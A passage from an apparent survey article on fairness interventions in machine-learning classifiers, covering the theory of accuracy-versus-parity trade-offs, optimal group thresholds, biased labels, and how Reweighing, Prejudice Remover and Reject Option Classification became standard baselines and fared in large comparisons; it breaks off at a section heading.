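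Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova conclude that open differences in treatment are preferable to hidden ones, which they argue generally give a worse trade-off between accuracy and parity. Their argument weakens the ethical case for a group-blind model, but it doesn't make separate thresholds lawful. An auditor can find a rule that names sex by reading a few lines of code, but finding the same effect in the weights on a candidate's sub-field takes a statistical study. A company worried about lawsuits may therefore prefer the group-blind model because it hides the difference in treatment, which is what Lipton and colleagues object to.

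## Why equal selection rates cost accuracy: the theory since 2011

If accuracy means agreement with the recorded labels, some of the accuracy these methods lose is unavoidable. On Census Income, about 30% of men and 11% of women have a high income, so any classifier that selects equal shares of both must disagree with some of those labels. Kamiran and Calders calculated the smallest possible loss for two simple cases, and later theorists found the rule that minimises it for classifiers that produce scores.

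### The straight-line trade-off

The first case is a perfect classifier, which reproduces every label. Its only disparity is the gap in base rates, and every prediction changed to narrow that gap becomes an error. Census Income has 16,192 women and 32,650 men, whose base rates differ by 19.45 percentage points. The table shows three ways to close that gap.

| Change to the perfect predictions | Women wrongly accepted | Men wrongly refused | Accuracy lost (points) |
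|---|---|---|---|
| Accept more women | 3,149 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Accept more women and refuse as many men | 2,105 | 2,105 | 8.6 |
| Refuse more men | 0 | 6,350 | 13.0 |

Accepting more women loses the least accuracy because they are the smaller group, so each changed prediction moves their acceptance rate further. The middle row keeps the total number of favourable predictions fixed, which matters to a bank with a limited number of loans.

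Kamiran and Calders proved that no classifier can do better than the first row, or than the second if the total has to stay the same. If p is the disadvantaged group's share of the population and q is the advantaged group's, the smallest losses are

- with no limit on the total: min(p, q) × the reduction in disparity
- with a fixed total: 2pq × the reduction in disparity

In both cases, accuracy falls linearly as disparity is reduced. On Census Income, it falls by 0.33 points for each point of disparity removed in the first case and by 0.44 in the second.

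Their second theorem covers an imperfect classifier whose predictions are changed at random within each group. Some of these changes correct mistakes, so the expected loss is only 2a − 1 times as large, where a is the classifier's accuracy. For their decision tree, which has an accuracy of 86.05% and a disparity of 16.48 points, the factor is 0.72. Closing the gap would lower accuracy by about 3.9 points, or 5.3 with a fixed total.

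The factor assumes that errors are equally common among all the predictions that might change, but on Census Income they aren't. So few women have high incomes that a prediction of low income for a woman is right more than 86% of the time. Accepting women at random would therefore reduce accuracy by somewhat more than 3.9 points.

### Changing the least certain cases first

A classifier that outputs scores can first change the predictions nearest the threshold, which are the most likely to be wrong, rather than choosing at random. Kamiran and Calders therefore expected the loss of accuracy to be very small at first, to grow faster as the uncertain cases ran out, and to approach a straight line once only confident predictions were left. They did not prove this, but they plotted the trade-off for three classifiers on Census Income, and changes based on scores reduced accuracy considerably less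 than random ones.

Preferential sampling, which also concentrates on borderline cases, has a similar advantage. It lowered the decision tree's accuracy by 1.75 points, while by the second theorem random changes with the same effect on disparity would have lowered it by about 3.1 points.

If scores near the threshold are evenly spread, the loss in accuracy grows roughly with the square of the disparity removed. Moving the threshold twice as far reverses twice as many decisions and doubles the average loss per reversal, so the total loss is four times as large. Removing half the disparity therefore loses a quarter as much accuracy as removing all of it, and removing the last fifth accounts for 36% of the total loss.

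Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, proved that removing each further point of disparity always raises the lowest achievable error by at least as much as removing the one before. One way to see why is to take two classifiers, each with the lowest error possible at its level of disparity, and toss a coin to decide which of them judges each person. The mixture's error and disparity both lie halfway between those of the two classifiers. The best classifier at that disparity must be at least as accurate as the mixture, so the curve of lowest error against disparity can't rise above the straight line between any two of its points.

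### The best pair of thresholds

The same reasoning leads to the most accurate rule for any level of disparity. Suppose the scores are accurate and there are n people. Accepting one more member of the disadvantaged group, with score r, lowers expected accuracy by (1 − 2r)/n and reduces the disparity by 1/(pn), so each point of disparity removed lowers accuracy by p(1 − 2r) points. Rejecting one more member of the advantaged group, with score r, lowers expected accuracy by (2r − 1)/n and reduces the disparity by 1/(qn), a loss of q(2r − 1) points of accuracy per point of disparity.

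If these prices differ at the two thresholds, the classifier can undo an expensive reversal, make a cheap one instead and gain accuracy at the same disparity. At the best pair of thresholds, both prices therefore equal a single number, λ. (It has nothing to do with the λ in Prejudice Remover's objective.) Solving for r gives

- disadvantaged group: accept if the score is above 1/2 − λ/(2p)
- advantaged group: accept if the score is above 1/2 + λ/(2q)

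At λ = 0, both thresholds are 0.5 and the classifier is as accurate as it can be. At λ = 0.1, the last point of disparity removed lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point, and the thresholds on Census Income are 0.35 for women and 0.57 for men.

Removing one point of discrimination never has to lower accuracy by more than the smaller group's share of the population, because at that limit the formula accepts or refuses everyone in that group. On Census Income the limit is 0.33 points of accuracy, which is what a perfect classifier loses for every point of discrimination removed. This is why Kamiran and Calders's curve straightens out as the remaining cases become more certain.

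Zeng and colleagues proved that no other rule is more accurate at the same disparity, provided the scores are exact and vary continuously. (One corollary in their paper omits the 2 in the denominators, but their general formula includes it.) If many people share a score, as with a decision tree, the best rule may have to choose randomly among those at the threshold. With more than two groups, each group still gets one threshold, and its distance from 0.5 is inversely proportional to the group's size for a given trade-off between accuracy and disparity. If the total number of acceptances is fixed, another number replaces 1/2 in both formulas.

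### How close the three methods can come

Reject Option Classification puts its thresholds at equal distances from 0.5, which is best only when the two groups are the same size (p = q). On Census Income, the women's threshold should be about twice as far from 0.5 as the men's, because accepting a woman narrows the gap in selection rates about twice as much as refusing a man.

The extra accuracy lost by using a symmetric band instead of the best thresholds depends on how much the groups differ in size. If scores near 0.5 are equally dense in both groups, and the groups make up shares p and q of the population, the band loses 1/(4pq) times as much accuracy for the same reduction in disparity. That is only 13% more on Census Income, but 2.8 times as much if the disadvantaged group makes up a tenth of the population.

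Searching over both the centre and the margin of the band removes this limitation. The best thresholds correspond to a centre of 1/2 + (λ/4)(1/q − 1/p) and a margin of λ/(4pq). On Census Income at λ = 0.1, the centre is 0.46 and the margin is 0.11.

AIF360's search can come close to any such pair, but it maximises balanced accuracy, so its result will usually lie off the best curve for plain accuracy. Zeng and colleagues showed that if the two kinds of error are weighted differently, a number that reflects those weights replaces 1/2 in the formulas. For balanced accuracy, that number is the overall base rate.

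Reweighing also implies a separate threshold for each group. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) confirm in *How to be fair?* that its weights multiply the odds of a favourable label by a constant for each group. A model that takes the protected attribute as an input and learns the weighted probabilities exactly therefore makes the same decisions as an unweighted model with a separate threshold for each group. On Census Income, the thresholds are about 0.28 for women and 0.58 for men.

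At those thresholds, accepting the last woman lowers accuracy by 0.15 points for each point of disparity it removes, and refusing the last man lowers it by 0.11. A slightly higher threshold for both groups would therefore give the same disparity with better accuracy. Reweighing comes near the best trade-off curve between accuracy and disparity here but doesn't lie on it, and it has no setting that would move it to another point.

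These limits come from Reweighing's formula, not from the use of weights. Zeng and colleagues designed a resampling method that can reach the whole curve. If a group's best threshold is H, the method multiplies the number of favourable records in that group by 1 − H and unfavourable records by H. A person whose original score was H then has a score of 0.5. At λ = 0.1, a favourable record for a woman on Census Income counts 1.9 times as much as an unfavourable one, compared with 2.6 times under Reweighing. The algorithm repeatedly resamples the data, trains a classifier, measures its disparity and adjusts the thresholds until the disparity reaches the chosen level, whereas Reweighing trains a classifier only once.

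Weighting errors differently in the training objective can have the same effect. Each threshold corresponds to a ratio of losses for the two kinds of error, as in Reject Option's loss matrix. Under the standard formula, given in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025), a threshold of 0.35 for women means that wrongly refusing a woman carries 1.9 times the loss of wrongly accepting one, if correct decisions carry no loss. Zeng and colleagues built an in-processing method on such losses, and a post-processing method that applies the thresholds directly. With unlimited data and a perfect learner, pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing all reach the same curve.

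Prejudice Remover sets neither costs nor thresholds, but its penalty has a similar effect. Imagine a model flexible enough to give every combination of features and group its own score. At the minimum of the objective, a tiny change in any score leaves the total unchanged. Working through that condition gives each group a threshold on the original scores of

1/2 + (η/4)(Lₛ − L)

where η is the penalty strength, Lₛ is the log-odds of the group's average score after training, and L is the log-odds of the overall average. When the remaining gap is small, the two groups' thresholds are at distances from 0.5 in the ratio q to p, as in the best rule.

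So the penalty could in principle stay close to the best curve. But the 2012 logistic regression is much less flexible than this ideal model. Even the ideal model may fall short of parity or overshoot it, because the penalty acts on average scores.

### Without the protected attribute at decision time

Using the best pair of thresholds requires knowing each person's group, which Kamiran and Calders did not want to use in decisions. They called such rules "top-lines". Their own methods could approach the performance of these rules but in theory never exceed it, because a model without the protected attribute has less information.

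Zeng and colleagues also found the best rule for this case. It estimates the probability that a person belongs to each group from the other features x, and sets an individual threshold of

1/2 + (λ/2) [P(advantaged | x)/q − P(disadvantaged | x)/p]

On Census Income at λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.37 for someone whose features suggest a 90% chance of being a woman, and 0.55 for someone with a 10% chance. A man with a record typical of women therefore gets the lower threshold. The most accurate group-blind rule thus uses proxies for sex, which is the hidden difference in treatment that Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova object to.

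### Estimating the best curve

Theorists have recently tried to make the best curve measurable. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate it using only each person's group membership and probability of a favourable label. They use one part of the data to estimate the thresholds and another to estimate the resulting error and disparity. They find the threshold pair for each level of disparity by repeatedly halving the range of possible λ values.

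On the Adult data, they estimated the curve using probabilities from a logistic regression, and every competing algorithm had a higher error than the estimated curve. They propose that researchers judge new methods by their distance from this curve, which would show how much room for improvement is left, while a comparison with a baseline shows only which of two methods is better. The true probabilities for a real dataset are unknown, though, so the estimated curve depends on the model used to predict them.

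*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) rewrites the thresholds in terms of log-odds and controls them with a single number, which a user can change after training to adjust the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

### Equal opportunity and equal base rates

Much of the accuracy loss so far comes from choosing statistical parity as the target. On Census Income, a perfect classifier would lose 6.4 points of accuracy to reach parity but none to reach equal opportunity, which it already satisfies.

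An imperfect classifier may still have to pay. Accepting a person with score r now narrows the gap only if that person's label really is favourable, which has probability r. Repeating the earlier calculation gives the thresholds that Zeng and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues report:

- disadvantaged group: 1/(2 + λ/p₁)
- advantaged group: 1/(2 − λ/q₁)

Here p₁ and q₁ are the shares of the whole population who belong to each respective group and have a favourable label. Reject Option's symmetric band doesn't generally match these thresholds, even when the groups are the same size, because p₁ and q₁ also depend on the groups' base rates.

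When two groups have equal base rates, a perfect classifier selects them at equal rates without losing accuracy, but an imperfect one may have to lose accuracy to do so. Suppose 40% of men and 40% of women are suitable for a job. The features identify every suitable man but don't distinguish suitable women from unsuitable ones, so every woman has a score of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepts 40% of men and no women. Accepting 40% of women at random closes the gap but lowers accuracy among women from 60% to 52%. Better information about women would reduce both the gap and the accuracy lost by closing it.

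Equal base rates and perfect prediction are also the two exceptions to the impossibility theorem. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Possibility of Fairness* that in all other cases, no classifier can equalise the false positive rate, the false negative rate and precision (the share of favourable predictions that are correct) at once. They found that if a user accepts small differences, many combinations of error rates come close to meeting all three conditions, even with a moderate gap in base rates. Small tolerances also help with parity in selection rates, because removing the last points of disparity reduces accuracy the most.

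Some fairness targets need a different kind of rule. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, studied sufficiency, which requires favourable and unfavourable predictions each to be equally reliable in every group. Thresholding the scores violates this condition even when they are the true probabilities. Their optimal classifier decides some cases at random.

### When the recorded labels are biased

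All these losses are measured against recorded labels. The loss is real if the labels are correct, as with the bank's repayment records, but if they come from prejudiced decisions, a classifier can lose measured accuracy by making better decisions. Kamiran and Calders wrote that with biased labels "insisting on high accuracy may be debatable". They still used accuracy on the recorded labels because any alternative would require assumptions about which labels were wrong, and would favour methods based on the same assumptions.

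Measured accuracy can differ widely from true accuracy when some labels are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 3,149 of the women with unfavourable labels in Census Income should have had favourable ones and every other label is right. The perfect classifier, which matches every recorded label, would then have a true accuracy of only 93.6%. A classifier that also accepted exactly those 3,149 women would be right about everyone, although its measured accuracy would be 6.4 points lower. One that accepted 3,149 other women instead would have the same selection rates and measured accuracy as that classifier, but its true accuracy would be only 87.1%.

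Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, studied the problem with simulations in which they knew both the fair and the biased labels. They generated some datasets and built others from COMPAS by treating its re-arrest records as the truth and adding bias to them. Their classifiers included a logistic regression with Reweighing and one with a penalty similar to Prejudice Remover's. They measured performance with an F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate.

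When Wick and colleagues added bias to fair labels that were independent of group, fairer classifiers often scored worse against the biased labels but better against the fair ones. Their advantage over the ordinary classifier grew with the amount of bias added. On COMPAS data where the supposedly true labels differed between groups, enforcing parity reduced performance when little bias was added and improved it only when the added bias was strong enough.

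The main result depends heavily on the assumption that the fair labels satisfy parity. As Wick and colleagues point out, this assumption alone doesn't guarantee the result, because a classifier that decides at random also satisfies parity. The simulations show that the result can occur, but not how often it does. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), the reviewers found the ideas unusually interesting but the technical contribution and the experiments weak.

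Wick and colleagues also simulated selection bias, which leaves some people out of the data without changing anyone's label. They removed favourable examples from the protected group while keeping label bias at 20%. Reweighing and the penalty both overcorrected, favouring the protected group. A version of the penalty that measured parity on a separate, unbiased, unlabelled sample avoided this.

Favier and colleagues give an explanation. Suppose a company's applicants include 200 men and 200 women, and half of each group is suitable. The company's file has lost half the suitable women, so it contains 50 suitable and 100 unsuitable women. A classifier that judges everyone correctly accepts 50% of the men in the file but only 33% of the women. To reach parity in the file, it would also have to accept 25 unsuitable women. If it accepted suitable and unsuitable people at the same rates among all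 the original applicants, it would accept 62.5% of the women and 50% of the men. This problem doesn't arise with pure label bias, because nobody is missing from the file and a fair classifier has equal selection rates there too.

By the same theory, Reweighing suits selection bias, not label bias. Its weights exactly undo a selection process that distorted the link between group and label but not the overall share of favourable labels. The experiments don't support this well. Reweighing overcorrected in the simulations by Wick and colleagues, though their data also contained label bias. Favier and colleagues tested it with a random forest, and it did worse against selection bias than they expected. They suspect that random forests respond weakly to the weights.

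Other weights can address label bias. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes a particular relationship between biased and fair labels, and uses it to derive example weights that recover the fair labels. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that training with an equal opportunity constraint finds the classifier that is most accurate on the true labels under several kinds of bias, including biased labelling of the disadvantaged group and missing examples from it.

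Such recovery is possible when the bias preserves the order of people within each group. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) shows that for the kind of bias Blum and Stangl studied, the best equal opportunity classifier on the biased data is still a pair of thresholds on the true scores. For example, an employer who marks every woman down by the same amount preserves the order among women, but penalising only mothers changes it.

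Even when the order is preserved, the data alone aren't enough to determine where the thresholds should be. Favier and colleagues proved that many different bias processes could have produced the same dataset, each requiring its own correction. Setting the thresholds therefore requires either information about how the labels were produced or better labels.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) uses a real dataset that records both people's guesses about how well students would do at school and how the students actually did. Researchers can train a classifier on the guesses and test it on the actual results, which are probably much less biased. Defrance and colleagues caution that such datasets are rare and often small, and this one covers only 856 students.

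## How the three became standard comparison points, 2018 to now

Nobody knows the best possible trade-off curve for a real dataset, so researchers usually judge a new method by comparing it with existing ones. Their choice of existing methods has depended heavily on software. Hort and colleagues found fewer than ten papers a year on bias mitigation for classifiers between 2009 and 2016, then 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018. By the end of 2018, three public code libraries offered ready-made methods for comparison.

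### From separate scripts to one toolkit

Themis-ml, a Python library by Niels Bantilan, came first. It offered Reject Option classification and the massaging method from Kamiran and Calders's article, and followed the interface of the popular machine learning library scikit-learn. In the FAccT tutorial from January 2018, one line of code wraps an ordinary logistic regression in Reject Option classification.

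The tutorial leaves θ at the library's default. On German Credit, averaged over 100 splits of the data, the unmitigated model gave men a lead of 9.2 points in favourable predictions. Reject Option classification overshot and gave women a lead of 4.0 points, while balanced accuracy fell from 61.9% to 55.4%. (The tutorial calls this figure AUC but calculates it from predicted labels, in which case the two are equal.)

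Sorelle Friedler and colleagues wrote the fairness-comparison code to test different methods under the same conditions. It included Prejudice Remover and a long-standing alternative, two naive Bayes. Bellamy and colleagues describe both libraries but don't mention Reweighing in either description.

AIF360 brought the three methods together in one toolkit later in 2018. Its first release included nine bias mitigation methods, of which four were for pre-processing, two for in-processing and three for post-processing. The two in-processing methods were Prejudice Remover and adversarial debiasing. Adversarial debiasing trains a classifier together with a second model, which is trained to predict each person's group from the classifier's output, and penalises the classifier when the second model is correct.

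Before the toolkits, a researcher who needed baselines for a new method had to find each method's original code, if it was public, convert her data to the format each program expected, and check that all of them measured disparity in the same way. In AIF360, every method takes a dataset object and returns another of the same kind, with the features, labels and protected attributes attached. Reweighing returns the training data with new weights, Prejudice Remover returns predicted labels, and Reject Option Classification takes one set of predictions and returns another. The researcher calls `fit` to train a method and `transform` or `predict` to apply it, and can then use the same few lines of code to compute the fairness measures for all of them. The toolkit also loads Adult, German Credit, COMPAS and four other datasets.

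Papers that use AIF360's convenient data loading also adopt the toolkit's decisions about the data. Hort and colleagues point out that, on COMPAS, AIF360 reduces six demographic categories to two, "Caucasian" and "not Caucasian".

Bellamy and colleagues wanted researchers to use AIF360 for benchmarking, and their paper includes a first comparison of the nine methods. Within days of the release, an outside researcher asked to add his own group's method. Hort and colleagues counted 13 methods in the toolkit as of March 2023, compared with four in Fairlearn, a similar library that Microsoft created.

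### What authors compared with up to 2022

Hort and colleagues collected their 341 papers up to July 2022, so their counts cover the early years of using the three methods as baselines. Of these papers, 324 reported experiments, and 308 of those compared the new method with at least one baseline. The unmitigated model was the most common, used in 254 of the 308 (82%). Only 30 tried deleting the protected attribute, and four included a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same label and so has no disparity.

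Comparisons with existing mitigation methods were less common. The table gives the share of papers that made each kind of comparison, and a paper can count in several columns.

| New method | Papers | No existing method | Pre-processing | In-processing | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | 114 | 44% | 48% | 32% | 14% |
| In-processing | 184 | 36% | 30% | 59% | 28% |
| Post-processing | 52 | 31% | 33% | 48% | 52% |

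Authors mostly chose baselines from the same stage as their own method, so using one baseline from each stage was never the general rule. Only one in seven pre-processing papers included a post-processing baseline.

Researchers also tended to choose the same benchmarks. Other authors had used 137 of the 341 methods as a benchmark at least once, and the 18 most popular had each been used in at least eight other papers. Kamiran and Calders's article was among the top five. The other four were two papers on training under fairness constraints, the paper that introduced adversarial debiasing, and one by Hardt and colleagues on equalised-odds post-processing, which changes some predictions at random until the groups' error rates match.

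Neither Prejudice Remover nor Reject Option Classification made the top five, although other in-processing and post-processing methods did. The figure for Kamiran and Calders may overstate the use of Reweighing, because the survey counts by publication and their article also presents massaging and sampling.

### Why authors choose them, and whether the reasons hold

The best-documented reason for their use as baselines is that the code is public and easy to run. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark of fairness methods on privacy-protected synthetic data, explains that it uses AIF360 because its implementations are standardised and widely used, and because mixing code from different sources would add differences unrelated to the methods.

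Code for many competing methods was harder to find. Hort and colleagues found public code for only 56% of the 341 papers they examined, and for a third of those they had to search the web because the paper gave no link. But public code doesn't explain why researchers would choose these three methods from the 13 in AIF360, and they could also use code from elsewhere. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2023) took three of the seven baselines in *FITNESS* from AIF360 and ran at least three others with code that the methods' original authors had released or checked.

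Another common reason for choosing these baselines is to cover all three stages. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fair Machine Learning Software*, point out that their baselines work at different stages. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of medication for opioid addiction, evaluates three "representative techniques", with Reweighing for pre-processing. Covering every stage helps readers who can intervene at only one, but it is a weaker test of the stages themselves, because no single method can represent a whole stage. For example, Reweighing, massaging and preferential sampling are all pre-processing methods from the same article, where they gave different trade-offs.

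Short running time matters because researchers repeat their experiments many times. *FairRF* (d'Aloisio and Moussa, 2026) covers eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute with 20 random splits each, so every baseline ran 160 times. The paper's own method, which searches for good random forest settings and alters the protected attribute in some training records, takes about ten minutes a run, or 27 hours for all 160. Reweighing and Reject Option Classification add little to the time needed to train one model, while tuning Prejudice Remover means training it repeatedly.

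The claim that the methods have few settings is true only of Reweighing, which has none. The other two both need tuning.

All three methods are easy to explain in a sentence, which helps in a paper with a page limit, but authors often get that sentence wrong. *Where to Intervene?* describes Reweighing as relying partly on resampling, which the original article presents as a separate method. The opioid study describes Reweighing as giving more weight to subgroups with limited data, although the weights leave each group's share of the total unchanged. Xiao and colleagues describe Reject Option classification as reversing favourable labels in the advantaged group and unfavourable ones in the disadvantaged group, without mentioning the critical region.

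AIF360's documentation may be partly to blame. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked the online documentation of 20 implementations from five fairness libraries. In AIF360's documentation, they found no description of Reweighing's general approach and no statement of which kind of fairness Reweighing or Prejudice Remover pursues.

Authors also reuse baselines so that readers can compare new results with older ones. That requires matching experiments, but the experiments differ even in their data. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025) shares its first two authors with *FITNESS*, yet the two papers use different versions of the same datasets.

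| | Adult records | COMPAS records | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, 2023 | 45,222 | 6,167 | 50 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2025 | 48,842 | 7,214 | 20 |
| d'Aloisio and Moussa, 2026 | 45,222 | 6,172 | 20 |

The names of the methods are most of what carries over from one of these papers to another, and an author has to run Reweighing again instead of copying its score from an earlier paper.

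The influence of reviewers is harder to document, because authors seldom report what reviewers asked for. Some justifications read as if the authors had a reviewer in mind. Wang and colleagues defend their choice of baselines on the grounds that Reweighing, adversarial debiasing and Reject Option classification come from machine-learning venues and are part of IBM's toolkit, while the other two come from software engineering venues. Popularity also became a reason for further use when d'Aloisio and Moussa chose "the main methods that have been used in the literature" as their existing methods, citing the survey by Hort, who is also a co-author of their paper. But 44% of the pre-processing papers in that survey compared with no existing mitigation method, so reviewers can't have consistently insisted on such comparisons.

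The three became standard for reasons unrelated to how hard they are to beat, which varies a good deal. On COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, the method that Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2023 cut logistic regression's statistical parity difference from 0.27 to 0.07. Reweighing reached 0.05 and Reject Option Classification 0.04, each with accuracy one point lower than the new method's. With a random forest, the new method cut the difference from 0.17 to 0.05 and Reweighing only to 0.15, so a test using only random forests would have made Reweighing look easy to beat.

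### A trio with changing members

Studies do not always use the three methods together. The two 2023 papers, by Xiao and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, combined Reweighing and Reject Option Classification with adversarial debiasing instead of Prejudice Remover.

The explanation may be the popularity of adversarial debiasing, since the paper that introduced it was already in the survey's top five. A less likely explanation is that Prejudice Remover in AIF360 works only with its own logistic regression, which is awkward in a study that compares several classifiers. Adversarial debiasing has a similar limitation. In Xiao and colleagues' results for Adult, its figures are identical for logistic regression, random forests and support vector machines, presumably because it trained its own neural network each time.

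Other authors have replaced Reject Option classification as well. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) reports results for Reweighing, adversarial debiasing and equalised-odds post-processing, and d'Aloisio and Moussa use the same three methods from AIF360. All three come from papers in the survey's top five. If any set of one method per stage is standard, this one may have a better claim than the set that includes Prejudice Remover and Reject Option classification.

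Defrance and colleagues criticise how often researchers compare new methods with a small, established set, mostly from 2016 to 2019, and ignore more recent work. Adversarial debiasing and equalised-odds post-processing date from that period. Reweighing, Prejudice Remover and Reject Option Classification are older, from 2009 to 2012.

### Papers from 2025 and 2026

A few recent papers show how much the choice of baselines varies, though they are too few to establish how common each choice is. In 2025, Xiao and colleagues used none of the three as baselines. They proposed a pre-processing method that changes the recorded group of some advantaged people with favourable labels, and compared it with five methods published between 2021 and 2025. They said these came from recent, significant research in flagship venues. Their paper still cites Reject Option classification as a representative example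 of post-processing and uses AIF360 for its datasets.

For IFFair, Yang and colleagues compared only with other pre-processing methods, seven in all. One was the 1/P(s, c) weighting that resembles Reweighing.

| Paper | Which of the three | Software | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Where to Intervene?* | Reweighing, Reject Option | AIF360 | Standardised, widely used code for all three stages |
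| d'Aloisio and Moussa | Reweighing | AIF360 | Main methods in the literature |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2025 | None | AIF360, original authors' code and earlier studies | Recent research from flagship venues |
| Yang and colleagues | None | Not stated | Same stage as their own method |

In the table, Reweighing and Reject Option Classification still appear in papers that rely on AIF360 for their baselines. Prejudice Remover does not appear, though Liu and colleagues compared their own penalty with its neural network version in 2025.

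### Neural networks and language models

Studies that include neural networks may still use older mitigation methods. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) is about large language models, but it evaluates eight traditional methods, including Reject Option classification and adversarial debiasing. It applies them to four conventional classifiers: logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a deep neural network.

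Researchers who try to remove bias from a language model itself tend to use different baselines. *RobustDebias* (2026), which retrains the language model BERT, compares its results with those of AutoDebias, CausalDebias, PCGU and FineDeb, which are also made for language models. It measures bias with tests such as StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which check whether a model rates stereotyped sentences as more likely than alternatives. These tests have no applicants to accept or refuse and no past decisions on record, so Reweighing has nothing to count and Reject Option Classification has no decisions to reverse.

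A language model that screens job applicants or loan requests, however, makes the kind of decision the three methods were built for. Reject Option Classification would be the easiest to try because it needs no retraining, but it does need a usable probability from the model for each applicant.

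## What the large comparisons measured, 2018 to 2026

Researchers who propose a new method also choose the baselines it is compared with. Since 2018, several research groups have instead compared many existing methods, usually without proposing a new one. Their results agree fairly well that Reweighing reduces disparity moderately and seldom loses much accuracy. Reject Option Classification can reduce disparity more, but how large its accuracy loss appears depends on which kind of accuracy a study reports. Prejudice Remover often ranks third of the three, though this may be partly due to how researchers tested it.

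### The first comparison, in 2018

Bellamy and colleagues tested the nine methods in AIF360's first release on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. They randomly split each dataset 25 times into 50% training, 20% validation and 30% test records. They ran most of the methods with both logistic regression and a random forest. Where possible, they chose the decision threshold with the highest balanced accuracy on the validation records.

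That choice suits Reject Option classification, because AIF360's version of the method also maximises balanced accuracy. The models with and without it were therefore optimised for the same metric, and any loss of accuracy came from the limit on disparity. The loss was still significant, although fairness improved a good deal. Reweighing also improved fairness well and lost little accuracy. The two post-processing methods that equalise error rates changed neither fairness nor accuracy much. Bellamy and colleagues drew no conclusion about Prejudice Remover.

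They call Reject Option classification a decent choice on average for users who can't access the model's internals, "although it is brittle". They don't define "brittle", but they probably mean that its results changed a lot from one split to the next. All the fairness measures varied much more than accuracy, especially on German Credit, where each test set held only 300 people. On COMPAS the improvements were more mixed, but Reweighing and Reject Option classification again looked like good choices.

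In a code example, Bellamy and colleagues calculate Reweighing weights from the Adult training records and apply them to the test records, which cuts the gap between men and women in the weighted labels from 0.202 to 0.012. The formula is designed to remove this gap, and a little remains because the four combinations of sex and label have slightly different shares in the test data. The example doesn't involve a classifier, so it doesn't show how fair a model trained with these weights would be.

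### Forty public models

In 2019, Friedler and colleagues, who had written the fairness-comparison code, tested how much results changed with the random split and with how researchers prepared the data. According to *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022), the 2019 study covered variants of four methods and left out post-processing, so it has no results for Reject Option classification.

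Biswas and Rajan (2020), in *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?*, followed the same practice and repeated every experiment ten times. The standard deviation between runs averaged 0.01 for accuracy, 0.03 for the statistical parity difference, and 0.04 for both the equal opportunity and average odds differences. A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between two methods on a single split may well be due to chance.

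Biswas and Rajan took 40 models from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share code and enter prediction competitions. They chose eight highly rated models for each of five datasets: Adult, German Credit, a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, loan applications to the lender Home Credit, and the passengers of the *Titanic*. Most were random forests or boosted trees. They applied seven methods from AIF360 to each model and ranked the methods by how well they reduced bias on seven fairness measures. A rank of 1 is the best, and seven equally good methods would each average 4.

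| | Models where it ranked first | Models where it reduced bias | Mean rank, all 40 | Mean rank, 10 least biased | Mean rank, 10 most biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | 7 | 39 | 3.03 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Prejudice Remover | 1 | 14 | 4.98 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Reject Option | 15 | 29 | 2.93 | 4.1 | 2.6 |

Reweighing and Reject Option classification performed almost equally well overall, but Reweighing did better on the models that were least biased to begin with, and Reject Option classification did better on the most biased. This makes sense because Reweighing applies one fixed correction, which can leave much of a large gap in place, while AIF360's version of Reject Option classification searches for thresholds that bring the gap within a set limit.

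Many of the most biased models predicted survival on the *Titanic*, and Reject Option Classification ranked first on all eight *Titanic* models. It cut the gap between women's and men's predicted survival rates from 64–81 percentage points to 3–5, just inside the software's default limit of 5. Accuracy fell by 14 to 18 points, to 63–66%. Predicting that everyone died would be right about 62% of the time, so the corrected models were of little use. Any method that closed the gap this much would have lost a lot of accuracy, because women survived far more often than men.

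The ranks don't reflect accuracy, so a method can come first even if it makes the model useless. For one logistic regression on Adult, Reject Option classification ranked first at reducing racial bias, but accuracy fell from 84.5% to 26.1%. (The paper's text says accuracy fell by 26.1%, but its table shows that it fell to 26.1%.) Only about a quarter of the people in Adult have a high income, so the corrected model must have predicted a high income for nearly everybody. AIF360's search should avoid such thresholds, since predicting a high income for everyone gives a balanced accuracy of only 50%, so something probably went wrong with this model's scores.

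Reweighing had no such failures among the seven models where it ranked first. It lowered their accuracy by at most 0.4 points. For three of these models, which predict income on the Adult dataset, the racial gap fell from 8–10 points to 2–4 points.

Prejudice Remover ranked first only once, on a Home Credit model. The model's F1 score fell from 0.094 to 0.002, so it had almost stopped predicting the rarer label. A model can always reduce the penalty in this way when one label is rare.

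The comparison also put Prejudice Remover at a disadvantage unrelated to its penalty, because AIF360's version trains its own logistic regression. Biswas and Rajan point out that in-processing methods ignore the original model's predictions. For most of the 40 models, they were therefore comparing a tuned forest or boosted-tree model with a different kind of classifier.

### Other classifiers and damaged data

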